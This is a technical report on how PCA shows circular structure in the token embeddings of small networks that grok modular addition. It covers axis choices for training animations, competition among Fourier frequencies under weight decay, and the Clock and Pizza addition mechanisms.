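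A random embedding of this size has an effective dimension of about 47, so judged by their variances alone, the embeddings of a network that answered nine test pairs in ten correctly were no more structured than noise. A ring could still be visible, because one circle could hold up to about 18% of the variance at an effective dimension of 50 (the 47 and 18% figures were calculated for this report). But a single circle can't have dominated the embeddings from the moment the network generalised.

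The delay varies a great deal with the type of network. Truong measured how much of the total fall in effective dimension was complete when test accuracy reached 90%:

| Network | Share of the fall already complete |
|---|---|
| Transformer without layer normalisation | 87% |
| Simple network without attention | 66% |
| Transformer with layer normalisation | 25% |

Layer normalisation rescales the vectors inside a network. Adding it to the transformer was the only change between the first and last rows, so it is a strong candidate for the cause of the difference between them, although the comparison used few seeds. One proposed explanation, that the effect arises because layer normalisation's output doesn't depend on the size of its input, failed in a follow-up experiment.

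The 87% seems to conflict with the curve that Liu and colleagues published, in which the entropy rises until generalisation and only then falls. Weight decay may explain part of the discrepancy. If it also acts on the embeddings, it shrinks their random starting values regardless, so the effective dimension can fall before the network generalises. Mehendale and Chopra observed such a fall in a different weight matrix, whether or not the network later generalised. Without weight decay on the embeddings, as in the earlier experiments, this early fall would not occur. Training the same network with and without weight decay on the embeddings would test this explanation.

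Truong also cites Yunis and colleagues, who found that low-rank weights appear at the same time as validation loss drops. This conflicts with the long delays Truong reports, perhaps because the studies used different networks and measures. Truong cites Sivasankar as well, who found that a Fourier measure reaches its final level about 1,700 steps before generalisation, close to the lead that Mehendale and Chopra found for restricted loss.

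### Later layers and another task

Timings measured in other parts of a network do not carry over to the embeddings. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured the entropy of variance shares in the activations just before the output layer. In all ten runs, this entropy fell below a fixed threshold before test accuracy reached 99%, by an average of 1,020 steps. This does not necessarily contradict the late fall in the embeddings, because the activations combine a and b, and test accuracy reaches 99% later than it reaches 90%. In networks without attention, the entropy fell in the same way but the networks did not generalise.

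Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) also studied the last layer before the output, with p = 113, in *Two Speeds of Learning*. They assessed the quality of its representations separately from the final linear step that turns them into answers. The representations improved gradually from early in training, while the final step remained fitted to the training pairs. A network could therefore arrange the numbers usefully and still fail on test pairs, which is one more reason not to expect a ring and high accuracy to appear at the same time.

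PCA showed no ring in a network trained on modular exponentiation. *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025) compares the first two components at epochs 1,725 and 1,750, just before and just after the network generalised. The points moved inwards and became more compact, but colouring them by properties such as their lowest prime factor or whether they were prime revealed no clear structure. A ring in counting order was unlikely because exponentiation gives the numbers a different natural order from addition. The plots still show that a network can generalise without any recognisable change of shape in PC1 and PC2.

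### Changes after generalisation

The embedding can keep changing after test accuracy becomes perfect, so an analysis that stops there can overstate the effective dimension of the final embedding. In some of Truong's networks with weak weight decay, the effective dimension stayed at about 22 for a while after generalisation. The overall size of the weights then roughly doubled, and the effective dimension fell to about 4, the value for two equal circles.

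Further training does not necessarily make the PCA plot cleaner, either. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) simulates a modular-addition network after it has memorised its training data. As the network generalised over about 1,000 steps, its Fourier features became more equal in strength and their directions became perpendicular. The paper interprets this as a set of equal circles in perpendicular planes.

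These two changes have opposite effects on PCA, because perpendicular planes make blending less likely while equal radii allow PCA to mix even perfect circles. A ring that was clear at one checkpoint could therefore blur at a later one even as the underlying circles improve, though this is an inference from the algebra that the simulation did not test. A Fourier transform of the scores at both checkpoints would distinguish mixing from real decay. With mixing, the power at each circle's frequency would hold steady in the embeddings as a whole while its share of PC1 fell.

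## Refitting the axes at each checkpoint or fixing them from the end of training

An analyst animating training from saved checkpoints can set the axes by running PCA separately on each checkpoint, or by running it once on the last checkpoint and projecting all the earlier embeddings onto those components. The two methods can produce very different animations of the same checkpoints.

### Movements that come from the axes

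Refitting the axes at each checkpoint can make a ring move in the plot even when the embeddings have barely changed. PCA leaves the direction and starting angle of a perfect circle arbitrary, so between frames a component can change sign and flip the ring, or the whole ring can rotate. A real circle is hardly more stable. In the roundest ellipse that Fuentes and colleagues measured, the two variances differ by 0.6%, and a disturbance half that size is enough to rotate the axes by 22.5 degrees (calculated here from the blending formula).

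In *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020) want the size of a change in any film of training to match the size of the change in the data. Nonlinear methods such as t-SNE do not meet this requirement. When an image classifier learned to recognise the digit 1, all the points in the plot moved dramatically, although the data had changed significantly only for images of that digit. A fixed linear projection meets the requirement because the position of each dot depends only on its own embedding. Refitted PCA can violate it because the axes depend on all the tokens.

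A more misleading change occurs when one circle grows larger than another. Suppose that p = 59 and that the circle of frequency 17 keeps a radius of 3 while the circle of frequency 3 grows from radius 2 to radius 4 (the radii are invented). PC1 and PC2 first show frequency 17, with tokens 7 apart as neighbours. Once the second circle passes radius 3, they show frequency 3 instead, with tokens 20 apart as neighbours. Frequency 17 now appears in PC3 and PC4, although the tokens have not moved on that circle.

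If the two planes are perpendicular, the switch happens between one frame and the next. With a chance overlap between the planes at d = 128, it is gradual. PC1 is already 11 degrees away from a pure wave of frequency 17 when the growing circle reaches radius 2.4, and it is still 11 degrees away from a pure wave of frequency 3 at radius 3.75 (calculated here). Between these radii, the ring dissolves and re-forms with its points in a different order. A viewer could easily conclude that the network had discarded one circle and built another.

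### Aligning refitted axes by rotation

Statisticians face the same problem when they refit PCA to resampled versions of a dataset to measure its uncertainty. *Statistical analysis of BATSE gamma-ray bursts* multiplies each refitted set of components by the original set. An entry of the product close to 1 or −1 identifies a matching pair, so the program can restore the original order and signs. However, the paper notes that components with nearly equal eigenvalues may also come back as mixtures of each other, which reordering cannot undo.

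A rotation can align the refitted coordinates at different checkpoints. Let S be the table of scores at one checkpoint, with p rows and q columns, and let R be the same table at a reference checkpoint. If the singular value decomposition of SᵀR is AΣBᵀ, then ABᵀ is the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that brings S as close as possible to R, and the aligned frame plots S·ABᵀ. Statisticians call this a Procrustes rotation, and *Bootstrap Confidence Regions for Learned Feature Embeddings* (2022) lists it among the usual ways of making refitted coordinates comparable. *Confidence Areas for Fixed-Effects PCA* (2014) notes that it requires every version of the table to have the same rows, which holds across checkpoints because the number tokens never change.

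The rotation has to cover every component that might exchange places. Aligning only PC1 and PC2 stops a ring from spinning, but it cannot bring back a circle that has moved to PC3 and PC4. For two circles, the rotation must therefore cover at least four components (q ≥ 4).

Fisher, Caffo and colleagues (2014), in *Fast, Exact Bootstrap Principal Component Analysis for p > 1 million*, correct the signs of refitted components but argue against rotating them into alignment, because the rotated axes are no longer principal components and the instability is informative. The same objection applies to films of training. If two circles have nearly equal radii for thousands of steps, an aligned film looks stable and hides the fact that PCA can't separate them. Showing the components' variances beside each frame would restore that information.

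Aligning a random embedding to a finished circle can also create a ring. With p = 53 and a rotation that can use only four components, about 8% of the variance in the aligned plot is at the circle's frequency, and the plot is still a cloud. With d = 256 and all the components available, the share is 84%, and the plot shows a ring (calculated for this report). Aligning each frame to the previous one, using only a few components, avoids most of this problem.

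Comparing whole subspaces gives a number for how similar two checkpoints are, instead of a film. *Beyond Embedding Transfer* (2026) does this for networks that begin training with embeddings from a donor network. It takes the 12 strongest patterns over the tokens at the start and at a later step, and averages the cosines of the angles between the two 12-dimensional spaces. Flips, rotations and swaps within the 12 don't affect the result. But the chance level is high. For p = 59, two unrelated 12-dimensional spaces would have an average cosine of about 0.39 (calculated here).

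### The untrained embeddings on the final axes

Liu and colleagues plotted one network's initial embeddings on two sets of axes. The embeddings looked random on their own first two principal components, but much of the final structure seemed to be there already on the first two components from the end of training. Liu and colleagues concluded that training partly consists of pruning the other dimensions.

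They compared this with the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large random network contains small subnetworks, called winning tickets, that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone. In their version, the winning tickets are directions in the embedding space.

Kitouni's *Some thoughts on Grokking* animates the embedding during training for addition modulo 59, with the axes fixed to the first two principal components from the end of training. The "perfect" arrangement is visible very early, except that tokens are locally out of order. Kitouni suggests that the network picks a good representation at initialisation and then removes the noise around it, and adds that this initial representation is better in wider embeddings.

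Two fixed axes can show only part of what the network learns. Kitouni mentions networks whose first two components show two circles lying on top of each other, and lower components are needed to tell them apart. A film on the first two axes would leave those components out.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested whether the final directions were useful to the network. At various points in training, they projected the embeddings onto the first n principal components from the end of training, rebuilt them from those coordinates alone, and measured accuracy. They repeated this with the first n components of the current checkpoint. The final components gave consistently higher accuracy across random seeds, and the first few were enough to reach 99%.

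This is stronger evidence than the plots, because directions that happened to contain a ring would not improve accuracy unless the later layers used them. The result also fits the lag inferred earlier, in which a network already relies on its circles while other directions have more variance. But it can't show that the circle was there before training, because the later layers could not yet produce correct answers.

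### How clear a ring amplification would give

The idea that the circle was present from the start makes a prediction that a short derivation can test (worked out here). Suppose that the entries of the initial embedding are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Take the p perpendicular waves over the tokens, including the constant, each scaled to length 1. For each wave u, the vector

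s = Σₐ u(a) E(a)

records where in the embedding space that wave lies. It has d random entries of variance 1, so its squared length is about d, and the vectors of different waves are independent.

Now let training multiply one of these vectors by a large factor and leave everything else alone. The first final component then points along s. When we project the initial embedding onto this direction, the chosen wave contributes a power of |s|², which is about d. Each of the other p−1 waves contributes the square of one coordinate of an unrelated random vector, which averages 1. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore about

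d / (p−1).

For d = 256 and p = 53, this ratio is 4.9. A circle needs both a cosine and a sine, and the ratio is nearly the same on both axes. The points would form a ragged ring with a radius about three times their scatter.

The ratio grows in proportion to d, which agrees with Kitouni's remark about width. The next table gives the figures for p = 53, with a token's typical displacement around the ring in places (one place is the spacing between neighbours).

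| Width d | Signal ÷ noise | Displacement around the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.2 | 5.4 places |
| 128 | 2.5 | 3.8 places |
| 256 | 4.9 | 2.7 places |
| 512 | 9.8 | 1.9 places |
| 1,024 | 19.7 | 1.4 places |

At a width of 256, most tokens are in the right part of the ring but the wrong place, much as in Kitouni's animation. The embedding would need a width of about 1,900 to reduce the typical displacement to one place.

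Amplifying the circle and pruning the noise produce the same picture if the software rescales each frame to fit the dots. Drawing all frames to the same scale would distinguish the two, because amplification would enlarge the circle, while pruning would shrink the scatter around it. Liu and colleagues did not apply weight decay to the embeddings, so nothing in their set-up automatically shrank unused directions, and amplification seems the more natural explanation for their network.

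### Every circle is there at the start

The derivation does not depend on the frequency of the wave, so a random embedding with p = 53 and d = 256 contains 26 ragged rings of about the same quality, one for each frequency. The final axes happen to show one of them. The derivation does not depend on the numerical order of the tokens either, so if we shuffle the tokens and look for a circle in the new order, we will find an equally good ring.

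With enough dimensions the rings can even be perfect. Ding and colleagues prove this in a footnote by counting equations. A projection that turns the embeddings into a perfect circle of frequency k needs two vectors, v and w, such that every token a satisfies

E(a)·v = cos(2πka/p) and E(a)·w = sin(2πka/p).

This gives 2p linear equations in 2d unknowns. The embeddings are random, so when d is at least p, the equations are almost certainly independent and have a solution. When d is smaller than p, there are more equations than unknowns and in general no solution.

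These circles can be sizeable. With d = 256 and p = 53, the directions that contain a perfect circle have nearly four times the variance of an average direction, and each axis is only about 27 degrees from the one that gives the ragged ring (both figures calculated for this report). As d falls towards p, the perfect circles shrink to almost nothing.

Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, prove more generally that when the dimensions vastly outnumber the points, any given distribution has some projection of pure Gaussian noise that approximates it. When the two numbers are comparable, many non-Gaussian shapes are still possible, though not all. They warn that searching for interesting projections can find apparent structure with no statistical significance.

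A circle found in the initial embedding with hindsight is weak evidence that the initialisation was special, because greater width makes all the circles clearer, including those that training never uses. Ding and colleagues drew 50 random embeddings at each of several widths, projected them onto the Fourier frequencies, and found that circularity rose with width. It remained unclear whether frequencies with higher initial circularity were more likely to survive training, although those with a stronger initial signal did survive more often.

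The rings in a random embedding may still be useful to a network. Ding and colleagues froze the embeddings at their random values and trained only the later layers, with p = 59. Test loss was sharply lower for d above 59 than for d below it, which they take as a sign that wide random embeddings already contain useful structure. Salah and Yevick's network with frozen embeddings never grokked, so such structure does not guarantee generalisation.

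### The control that the film needs

The final axes come from a network that began at this initial embedding, so the natural control is to project a fresh random embedding onto the same axes. If the fresh embedding also showed a ring, the ring would not be evidence about the starting values. For p = 53 and d = 256, we can calculate the plane's purity (its share of variance at the circle's frequency) under different accounts of training.

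| Embedding projected onto the final axes | Expected purity |
|---|---|
| Initial embedding, if training amplified a ring already in it | 84% |
| Initial embedding, if training added a circle in an unrelated plane | 20% |
| Fresh random embedding | 4% |

The value in the middle row is 20%, even though the new circle in that case is unrelated to the initial values, because the final embedding is the sum of the initial one and everything that training added. A trace of the initial wave therefore remains in the final axes. The 20% assumes that the finished circle is five times as wide as the initial ring at that frequency, which gives the circle half of the final variance if nothing else changes. With a smaller finished circle, the trace would be stronger.

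An initial purity above that of the fresh embedding is therefore necessary but not sufficient evidence that training amplified an existing circle. A purity of 20% would easily exceed the control's but would still be consistent with training building the circle from nothing. Only a value near 84% would favour amplification. The ring that Liu and colleagues describe sounds closer to 84%, but they judged it by eye and reported neither a purity nor a control.

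Even a purity of 84% would show only that the circle grew in the plane where its frequency already lay. A second control would project the initial embedding onto the initial planes of frequencies that later died out. If the rings in those planes looked just as clear, the initial embedding would have contained the surviving circle in the same sense that it contained all the circles that died out.

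### Which axes answer which question

Refitted axes show the directions in which the embeddings vary most at each checkpoint. They are useful for finding when a circle becomes the largest structure, and the jumps between components help show when this happens. Axes fixed from the end of training show how the embeddings reached their final arrangement. They can show a circle growing long before it dominates the variance, but they miss any circle that grew for a while and then disappeared.

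A compromise is to fit PCA once to all the checkpoints together. *VISReg* (2026), a paper on training image encoders, does this for the frames of a video so that the colours in its pictures stay consistent. Joint axes could capture a circle that was strong only midway through training. They could also capture slow drift in the embeddings, which adds variance across checkpoints.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that random walks trace Lissajous curves under PCA. They also applied PCA to the weights of real networks over the course of training, and the variances resembled those of a random walk with drift. A smooth path on joint axes therefore needs to be compared with a random walk before it is interpreted as learning.

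An analyst cannot use final or joint axes to detect a circle while training is running, because both depend on checkpoints that do not yet exist. At step 1,000 of Kitouni's run, an observer would not have had the two directions that make the early ring visible, or any reason to prefer them to the planes of the other 28 frequencies. During training, the analyst can instead refit PCA to the latest checkpoint, or track the Fourier power of every frequency and compare it with the level for shuffled tokens.

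## Why a few circles come to carry most of the variance

A random embedding contains every Fourier frequency at nearly the same strength, so its leading principal components show no clean circle. During training, some frequencies strengthen or hold steady while the rest fade. The circles PCA can find depend on how many frequencies remain and how unequal their strengths are.

### From 29 frequencies to a handful

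Ding and colleagues tracked the power of all 29 frequencies in a network with p = 59. The network concatenates the 128-entry embeddings of a and b and passes them through two hidden layers of 100 neurons. They trained it for 30,000 steps on 80% of the pairs, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.5. By the end, the power of all but three to five circles had fallen almost to zero.

The frequencies start with similar power. In a random embedding of this size, a frequency's power typically differs from the average by about 9%, and the strongest of the 29 is only about 18% above the average (calculated here).

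A few circles come to carry most of the variance because the gradient, the adjustment that reduces the training loss, offsets weight decay for some frequencies and not others. Weight decay multiplies every entry of the embedding matrix by the same factor, 0.995 per step in this network, so on its own it leaves each frequency's share of the variance unchanged. Suppose that the gradient keeps four frequencies at their initial size and the other 25 only decay. The four frequencies' share of the variance would rise from 14% at the start to 54% after 200 steps and 96% after 500 (calculated for this report).

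Ding and colleagues found that the gradient on the embeddings peaked around step 100 and was close to zero after step 1,000, and concluded that weight decay dominates from then on. Under weight decay alone, the surviving circles would lose half their radius every 138 steps, but they did not. This is likely because the optimiser, AdamW, divides each gradient by its own recent size, so even a tiny gradient can offset the decay.

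Without weight decay, all the frequencies survived and the network failed to generalise. Fewer frequencies survived as weight decay increased, and more survived as p increased or the embedding widened from 16 to 128. Ding and colleagues compare width to an ecosystem's resources, which can support more species when they are more plentiful. Wider embeddings may also keep more frequencies because the relative spread of the initial powers shrinks as 1/√d, so fewer frequencies start with much less power than the rest.

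### How much the starting point decides

To find out what makes a frequency survive, Ding and colleagues trained 50 networks from each of 10 random embeddings, varying the later layers' starting weights and the choice of training pairs. The correlation between a frequency's initial power and the share of runs in which it survived was 0.85. This correlation uses averages over many runs, and a strong frequency could still die out in a single run.

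They also changed the initial power of one frequency directly. When they raised it far above the rest, that frequency survived in nearly every run, and when they lowered it far below, the frequency rarely survived. In another experiment, they left only two frequencies with substantial power. The stronger one always survived, and the weaker one survived more often when it started with more power. Low initial power makes a frequency less likely to survive but does not rule it out, since training sometimes revived frequencies that had started with almost none.

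Frequencies whose power held up best over the first few steps were also more likely to survive. A linear classifier that used initial power and early growth separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. But if three to five of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that every frequency will die is right 83% to 90% of the time. Unless the data contained equal numbers of both groups, the classifier did no better than this. The interventions are stronger evidence than the classifier's accuracy.

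Ding and colleagues then modelled how the circles affect one another. Let x be the list of the frequencies' powers. They fitted

dx/dt = Ax + b,

where the entry of A in row i and column j gives the effect of circle j on the growth of circle i. Some entries were positive and others negative, so some circles helped each other and others competed. They had begun with the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey, which also contain products of the populations, but those had so many free parameters that the computed curves soon became unstable.

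The linear equation fitted the first 1,000 steps almost perfectly, but with 29 frequencies it has 870 coefficients, so a close fit is not surprising. A version with most of the coefficients set to zero still followed the curves reasonably well, which is better evidence that the interactions are simple. Because the coefficients were fitted to the same run, the equation describes how the circles grew but does not predict which ones will come to carry most of the variance.

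### A race within each neuron

He et al. explain how a small initial lead can become decisive. Their network uses p = 23 and has a single hidden layer of 512 neurons, with no separate embedding matrix. Each neuron has one input weight per token and one output weight per answer, and both sets of weights start as random mixtures of all 11 frequencies.

For one frequency in one neuron, let α be its strength in the input weights and β its strength in the output weights. Let D be the misalignment, which is twice the input phase minus the output phase. Early in training, with small weights, the full addition table and neurons that square their input,

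dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D

dD/dt ≈ −p(4β − α²/β) sin D.

None of these equations contains another frequency, so at this stage each frequency grows independently. Growth accelerates because it depends on products of strengths. For a frequency that starts aligned with α = √2·β, the equations reduce to dβ/dt = 2pβ². If one such frequency starts 10% stronger than another, it is twice as strong once it has grown tenfold and 11 times as strong once it has grown a hundredfold (worked out here). Under exponential growth at equal rates, the lead would have stayed at 10%.

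A frequency also has an advantage when its misalignment D is small, since cos D is largest when D is zero. He et al. proved that if all frequencies start equally strong, the one with the smallest misalignment dominates with high probability.

The result does not fully extend to ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs. A ReLU neuron that started with a single frequency kept it but also developed small components at other frequencies, such as three and five times the original. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a single ReLU neuron trained on the full table without weight decay need not settle on one frequency, so single-frequency neurons are common but not guaranteed.

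A network can use many frequencies even when each neuron settles on one. Together, the 512 neurons here used all 11. The table of input weights gives each token a vector of 512 numbers, so it is the closest thing to an embedding matrix in this network. PCA of this table would give 22 components, each with about 4.5% of the variance. If the neurons' frequencies and phases are effectively random, PC1 and PC2 would probably have different frequencies, and plotting them against each other would show no ring (this report's own calculation).

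Two differences could explain why Ding and colleagues found so few circles. All the neurons in their network take the same embeddings as input, so every neuron can use a circle that grows there. Their weight decay also shrinks weights by 0.5% per step, compared with 0.02% when He and colleagues used weight decay. No experiment has separated the two explanations.

### Why the competitors are waves

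The equations above assume that Fourier frequencies are the right things to track. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives this from the training data. For the examples in which a has a fixed value x, a table of b against the correct answer has nonzero entries only where the answer is b + x, so the table shifts every number x places around the ring. Sine and cosine waves keep their frequency under every such shift, which is also why they were the eigenvectors of a circulant similarity table.

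For small weights, the main part of the gradient depends on the data only through these tables, so the equations split by frequency. Let u, v and w be complex numbers that give the size and phase of one frequency in a neuron's weights for a, for b and for the answer. Then

du/dt ≈ C·w·v̄ − λu,

where λ is the weight decay, C is a constant and the bar reverses the phase. The equations for v and w have the same form.

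These equations imply that a frequency must start above a certain strength to survive. If u, v and w all have size s and their phases are aligned, then ds/dt = Cs² − λs, where λ is the weight decay. The frequency grows if s is above λ/C and fades if it is below, so doubling the weight decay doubles the starting strength it needs (worked out here). In Wang and colleagues' experiments with p = 113 and 2,000 neurons, most neurons shrank towards zero, and those that grew were concentrated on one frequency.

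The data explain why the candidates are waves, but not which frequencies come to dominate. When p is prime, multiplying every token by the same number can turn any frequency into any other, so the complete addition table favours none of them. The choice has to come from the random starting weights and, when the network trains on only part of the table, from which pairs that part includes. This fits the finding that runs differing only in their random seed settle on different frequencies.

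Wang and colleagues tested the simplified equations by running them and a real network from the same starting weights. About half of the 50 neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations correctly predicted it for 93% of these. That percentage is based on only about 25 neurons. The test also used p = 7, which has only three frequencies, so guessing would be right a third of the time. In larger networks, the simplified and real gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the approximation holds throughout training.

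The method also works for XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit. It predicts patterns containing only the values 1 and −1, and these appeared in the trained weights. By our calculation, two such components would put the tokens on the corners of a rectangle. The circles in modular addition therefore reflect the operation in the training data, not a general tendency of neural networks to form circles.

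### What weight decay does

He et al. divide training into three stages, based on a run with 75% of the pairs and a weight decay of 2.0. While the network memorises, all the frequencies in a neuron grow at different speeds, producing an impure Fourier pattern that fits the training pairs. In the second stage, the loss gradient continues to strengthen each neuron's leading frequency while weight decay removes the others, and the test loss drops sharply. From about step 10,000, the gradient is so small that weight decay dominates, and test accuracy slowly rises towards 100%. The order of these stages resembles that of the phases Nanda et al. found in their transformer.

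Weight decay also keeps learning going after the network has fitted its training data, according to Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*. They consider networks with squared error and no bias terms. Because weight decay constantly pulls the weights down, the outputs never quite reach their targets. For a network with one hidden layer, the missing fraction of a given output pattern is

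2λ / (Λ + 2λ),

where Λ measures how strongly small changes to the weights can change that pattern, and λ is the suitably scaled weight decay. If Λ is 18 times λ, 10% is missing, and if Λ is only twice λ, half is missing. This leftover error continues to strengthen the Fourier patterns even when every training answer is already correct.

In a network with p = 97, Pracher and colleagues saw these patterns sharpen between updates 3,000 and 20,000, after training accuracy had levelled off for much of that time. However, they measured the network's sensitivity to weight changes, not its embeddings. Their theory also predicts that the delay before generalisation is proportional to 1/(learning rate × weight decay), and thousands of small networks with p = 23 and a smaller set of transformers followed this rule. They note that models with fixed features can show the same scaling, so the timing alone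 does not prove that features are growing.

Too much weight decay stops the Fourier patterns from growing strong enough for the network to generalise, and even more stops it from fitting its training data. Wang and colleagues saw a similar range. Without weight decay, their network memorised all its training pairs but failed on every test pair. It generalised with a weight decay of 0.0001 and did not converge at 0.001.

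A few circles can come to carry most of the variance even when weight decay does not act on the embeddings, as in Liu and colleagues' network, but only by growing. In the example with four surviving frequencies out of 29, the four circles would need to become about 12 times as wide to carry 96% of the variance (calculated for this report).

### Forces between pairs of tokens

Muşat explains the circles using the positions of token pairs, without referring to frequencies. In Muşat's two-dimensional networks, the position of the pair (i, j) is the sum of its two embeddings, and the later layers have to divide the plane into regions, one or more for each answer.

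- **Clustering.** Pairs with different answers repel each other with a strength of 1/distance, because a narrow gap needs a steep boundary. Pairs with the same answer attract each other with constant strength.
- **Alignment.** A pair pushes others with the same answer outward along its own direction and pushes those with different answers the opposite way. It affects only pairs on its own side of the origin.

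Clustering favours grids because many pairs with the same answer land on the same spot, while alignment favours circles because all pairs with the same answer land on one line through the origin.

Weight decay supports both clustering and alignment. It limits the slopes in the later layers, which keeps the boundaries wide enough for clustering to act at a distance. It also keeps the neurons' bias terms small, so their boundaries pass close to the origin, as alignment requires.

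Muşat simulated 17 particles that moved only under these forces, and they formed circles, grids and imperfect grids like those in the trained networks. With the alignment force at 0.5, 1 and 2, circles appeared in 0, 17 and 56 of 100 simulations. These forces are enough to produce the shapes. But Muşat based the formulas on a simplified picture of the classifier rather than deriving them from the loss, so real embeddings could form the same shapes in another way. The simulation also can't show why a few circles come to carry most of the variance, because it runs in two dimensions, which have room for only one circle, and rescales the particles at every step.

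### Whether the output layer moves first

Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Beyond Neural Collapse* that the output weights settle into a plane first and then cause the embeddings to do the same. The output layer has one weight vector per answer, and the loss can push the last hidden layer's activity only along combinations of these vectors. If the vectors all lie in one plane, every push lies in it too. Tan and colleagues also assume that the hidden activity is a fixed linear function of the sum of the two embeddings, in which case the loss moves the embeddings only within a matching plane and weight decay removes their components in all other directions.

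The output layer tends to learn faster than the embeddings at first because every training pair contributes to its gradient. A token's embedding receives a gradient only from the pairs that contain the token, about 2% of all training pairs when p = 97, and that gradient passes through the layers in between. But an optimiser like AdamW evens out differences in gradient size, so the embeddings don't necessarily lag in every network.

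Tan and colleagues made PCA plots of the embeddings and the output weights only at the end of training, for a network with p = 97, and both show a circle. Their experiment therefore does not test the timing, and they rely on earlier studies for the order of events.

Other evidence is mixed. Truong measured a late fall in the embeddings' effective dimension, which would fit a lag in the embeddings. But Chou and colleagues found that the representations in the last hidden layer improved early, while the final linear step was still fitted to the training pairs. Measuring the effective dimension of both the embeddings and the output weights at the same checkpoints would show which changes first in a given network.

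### One circle or several?

Tan and colleagues describe a network that ends with a single circle, but Ding and colleagues never obtained such a network. When Ding and colleagues kept only one circle in the embeddings, the loss stayed high. It was still considerable with two circles and close to zero with three. When they started training with only the eventual strongest frequency in the embedding, other frequencies grew back and the network finished with four circles.

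A network can succeed with fewer than three circles. One that started with only the two strongest frequencies from an earlier run used just those two and reached a loss of about 10⁻⁷. When the two starting frequencies were chosen at random, the network ended up with at least three circles.

The accounts differ mainly in their assumptions and measurements. The networks are too similar to explain the conflict, since both receive a and b side by side, have ReLU or similar hidden layers, and learn addition modulo a prime. A plot of PC1 against PC2 can show a single circle even when PC3 to PC6 contain two more, so Tan and colleagues' plots do not establish that their network had only one.

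Their theorems do not establish it either. They assume that the output weights already lie in a plane, and prove that equal spacing around a circle is then the best arrangement. The theorem about embeddings also assumes that the sum of two embeddings always points towards the correct answer, which cannot be true all the way around a circle. In the arrangement that the theorem selects, with p = 97, tokens 0 and 48 are neighbours, so the sum of their embeddings points between them, exactly opposite to the direction for the correct answer, 48. The same happens for 48 of the 97 possible differences between a and b (worked out here). A real network can avoid this problem because its hidden layers are not linear.

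Tan and colleagues' most useful argument is that weight decay can favour solutions that use few dimensions. They compare the circle with a simplex, an arrangement in 96 dimensions in which all 97 answers are equally far apart. Theories of ordinary classification predict a simplex. The circle separates the answers less well, but its output weights have a much smaller nuclear norm (the sum of their singular values). Weight decay penalises this norm when the weights are a product of two layers. In their worked example, the circle is the better solution once weight decay exceeds about 0.003.

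That example uses a scale at which both arrangements give the correct answer a probability below 3%. The table below shows how much the scores must be scaled up for that probability to reach 90%, and adds an arrangement with three equal circles. The two nuclear norms come from Tan and colleagues, and the other figures were calculated for this report.

| Arrangement of the 97 answers | Nuclear norm at unit length | Scale needed for 90% probability |
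|---|---|---|
| One circle | 13.9 | about 1,400 |
| Three circles (k = 1, 5 and 22) | 24.1 | about 14 |
| Simplex | 96.5 | about 7 |

One circle has the lowest nuclear norm, but it needs a scale 100 times larger than three circles do. Large scales require large weights, which weight decay also penalises. Three circles have a quarter of the simplex's nuclear norm and need only twice its scale. By this argument, weight decay favours a few circles over both one circle and the simplex, in agreement with Ding and colleagues.

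He and colleagues found a similar benefit in networks they built by hand with 128 neurons and p = 23. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.03 with four and almost zero with eight. The idea that the output layer confines the embeddings can also allow for several circles. If the output weights occupy six dimensions, then by the same reasoning the embeddings are confined to six dimensions, which is enough for three circles.

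### What this means for the principal components

As other frequencies fade, the remaining circles become easier to find with PCA, because the variance that would have hidden them disappears. But the more circles remain, the less of the variance a single two-component plot can show. With three equal circles, any two components hold a third of the variance, and with five they hold a fifth.

Unequal growth helps PCA separate the surviving circles because it opens a gap between their eigenvalues. In the accelerating competition that He and colleagues describe, a small initial lead can grow into such a gap.

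The gap between circles is not guaranteed to last, because the equations for that race apply only while the weights are small. Once the loss is low, the leading circle is under less pressure to grow, and a slower one can catch up. In He and colleagues' trained network, neurons of all frequencies had nearly equal strengths. If the surviving circles in an embedding matrix also end up nearly equal in variance, PCA can mix them even though training has removed everything else, and a ring that was clear partway through training could blur by the end.

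## What a circle in the leading components says about the computation

A ring in the plane of PC1 and PC2 shows where the token embeddings lie, but the later layers determine how the network uses them to add. To find out how, researchers have to change the embeddings or examine the network's outputs. Zhong and colleagues did both with two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. Model A has constant attention, so it combines the two tokens in fixed proportions. Model B has standard attention, so the proportions depend on the tokens. For both models, PCA shows three circles in the first six components.

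### Keeping only the circles

In a method they call circle isolation, Zhong and colleagues replaced the embedding matrix with its projection onto a few principal components, left the other weights unchanged and measured accuracy. With only PC1 and PC2, Model A answered 32.8% of the pairs correctly. Guessing would give 1.7%, so the later layers use the circle in these two components. With the first six components, Model A reached 91.4% and Model B reached 100%.

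The two networks also fail differently. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles, Model A's accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a−b, while Model B's accuracy did not depend on a−b. Isolating circles therefore gives more information than the plot, as did Liu and colleagues' accuracy test on the final components. Accuracy alone shows that a network uses a set of directions, and the pattern of errors gives a clue to how the network uses them.

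### Two ways to add on a circle

Nanda and colleagues had found a method that adds the angles of a and b by multiplying their coordinates. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Clock. They call Model A's method the Pizza, which starts from the midpoint between the two tokens instead.

On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 4, 2 + 3 and 11 + 6 all give 5. The midpoints of these pairs lie on one line through the centre, but some are on one side of the centre and some on the other. The possible answers therefore divide the disc into pairs of opposite slices, and finding the right pair of slices gives the sum. Write w for 2πk/p. The midpoint of a and b is

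cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

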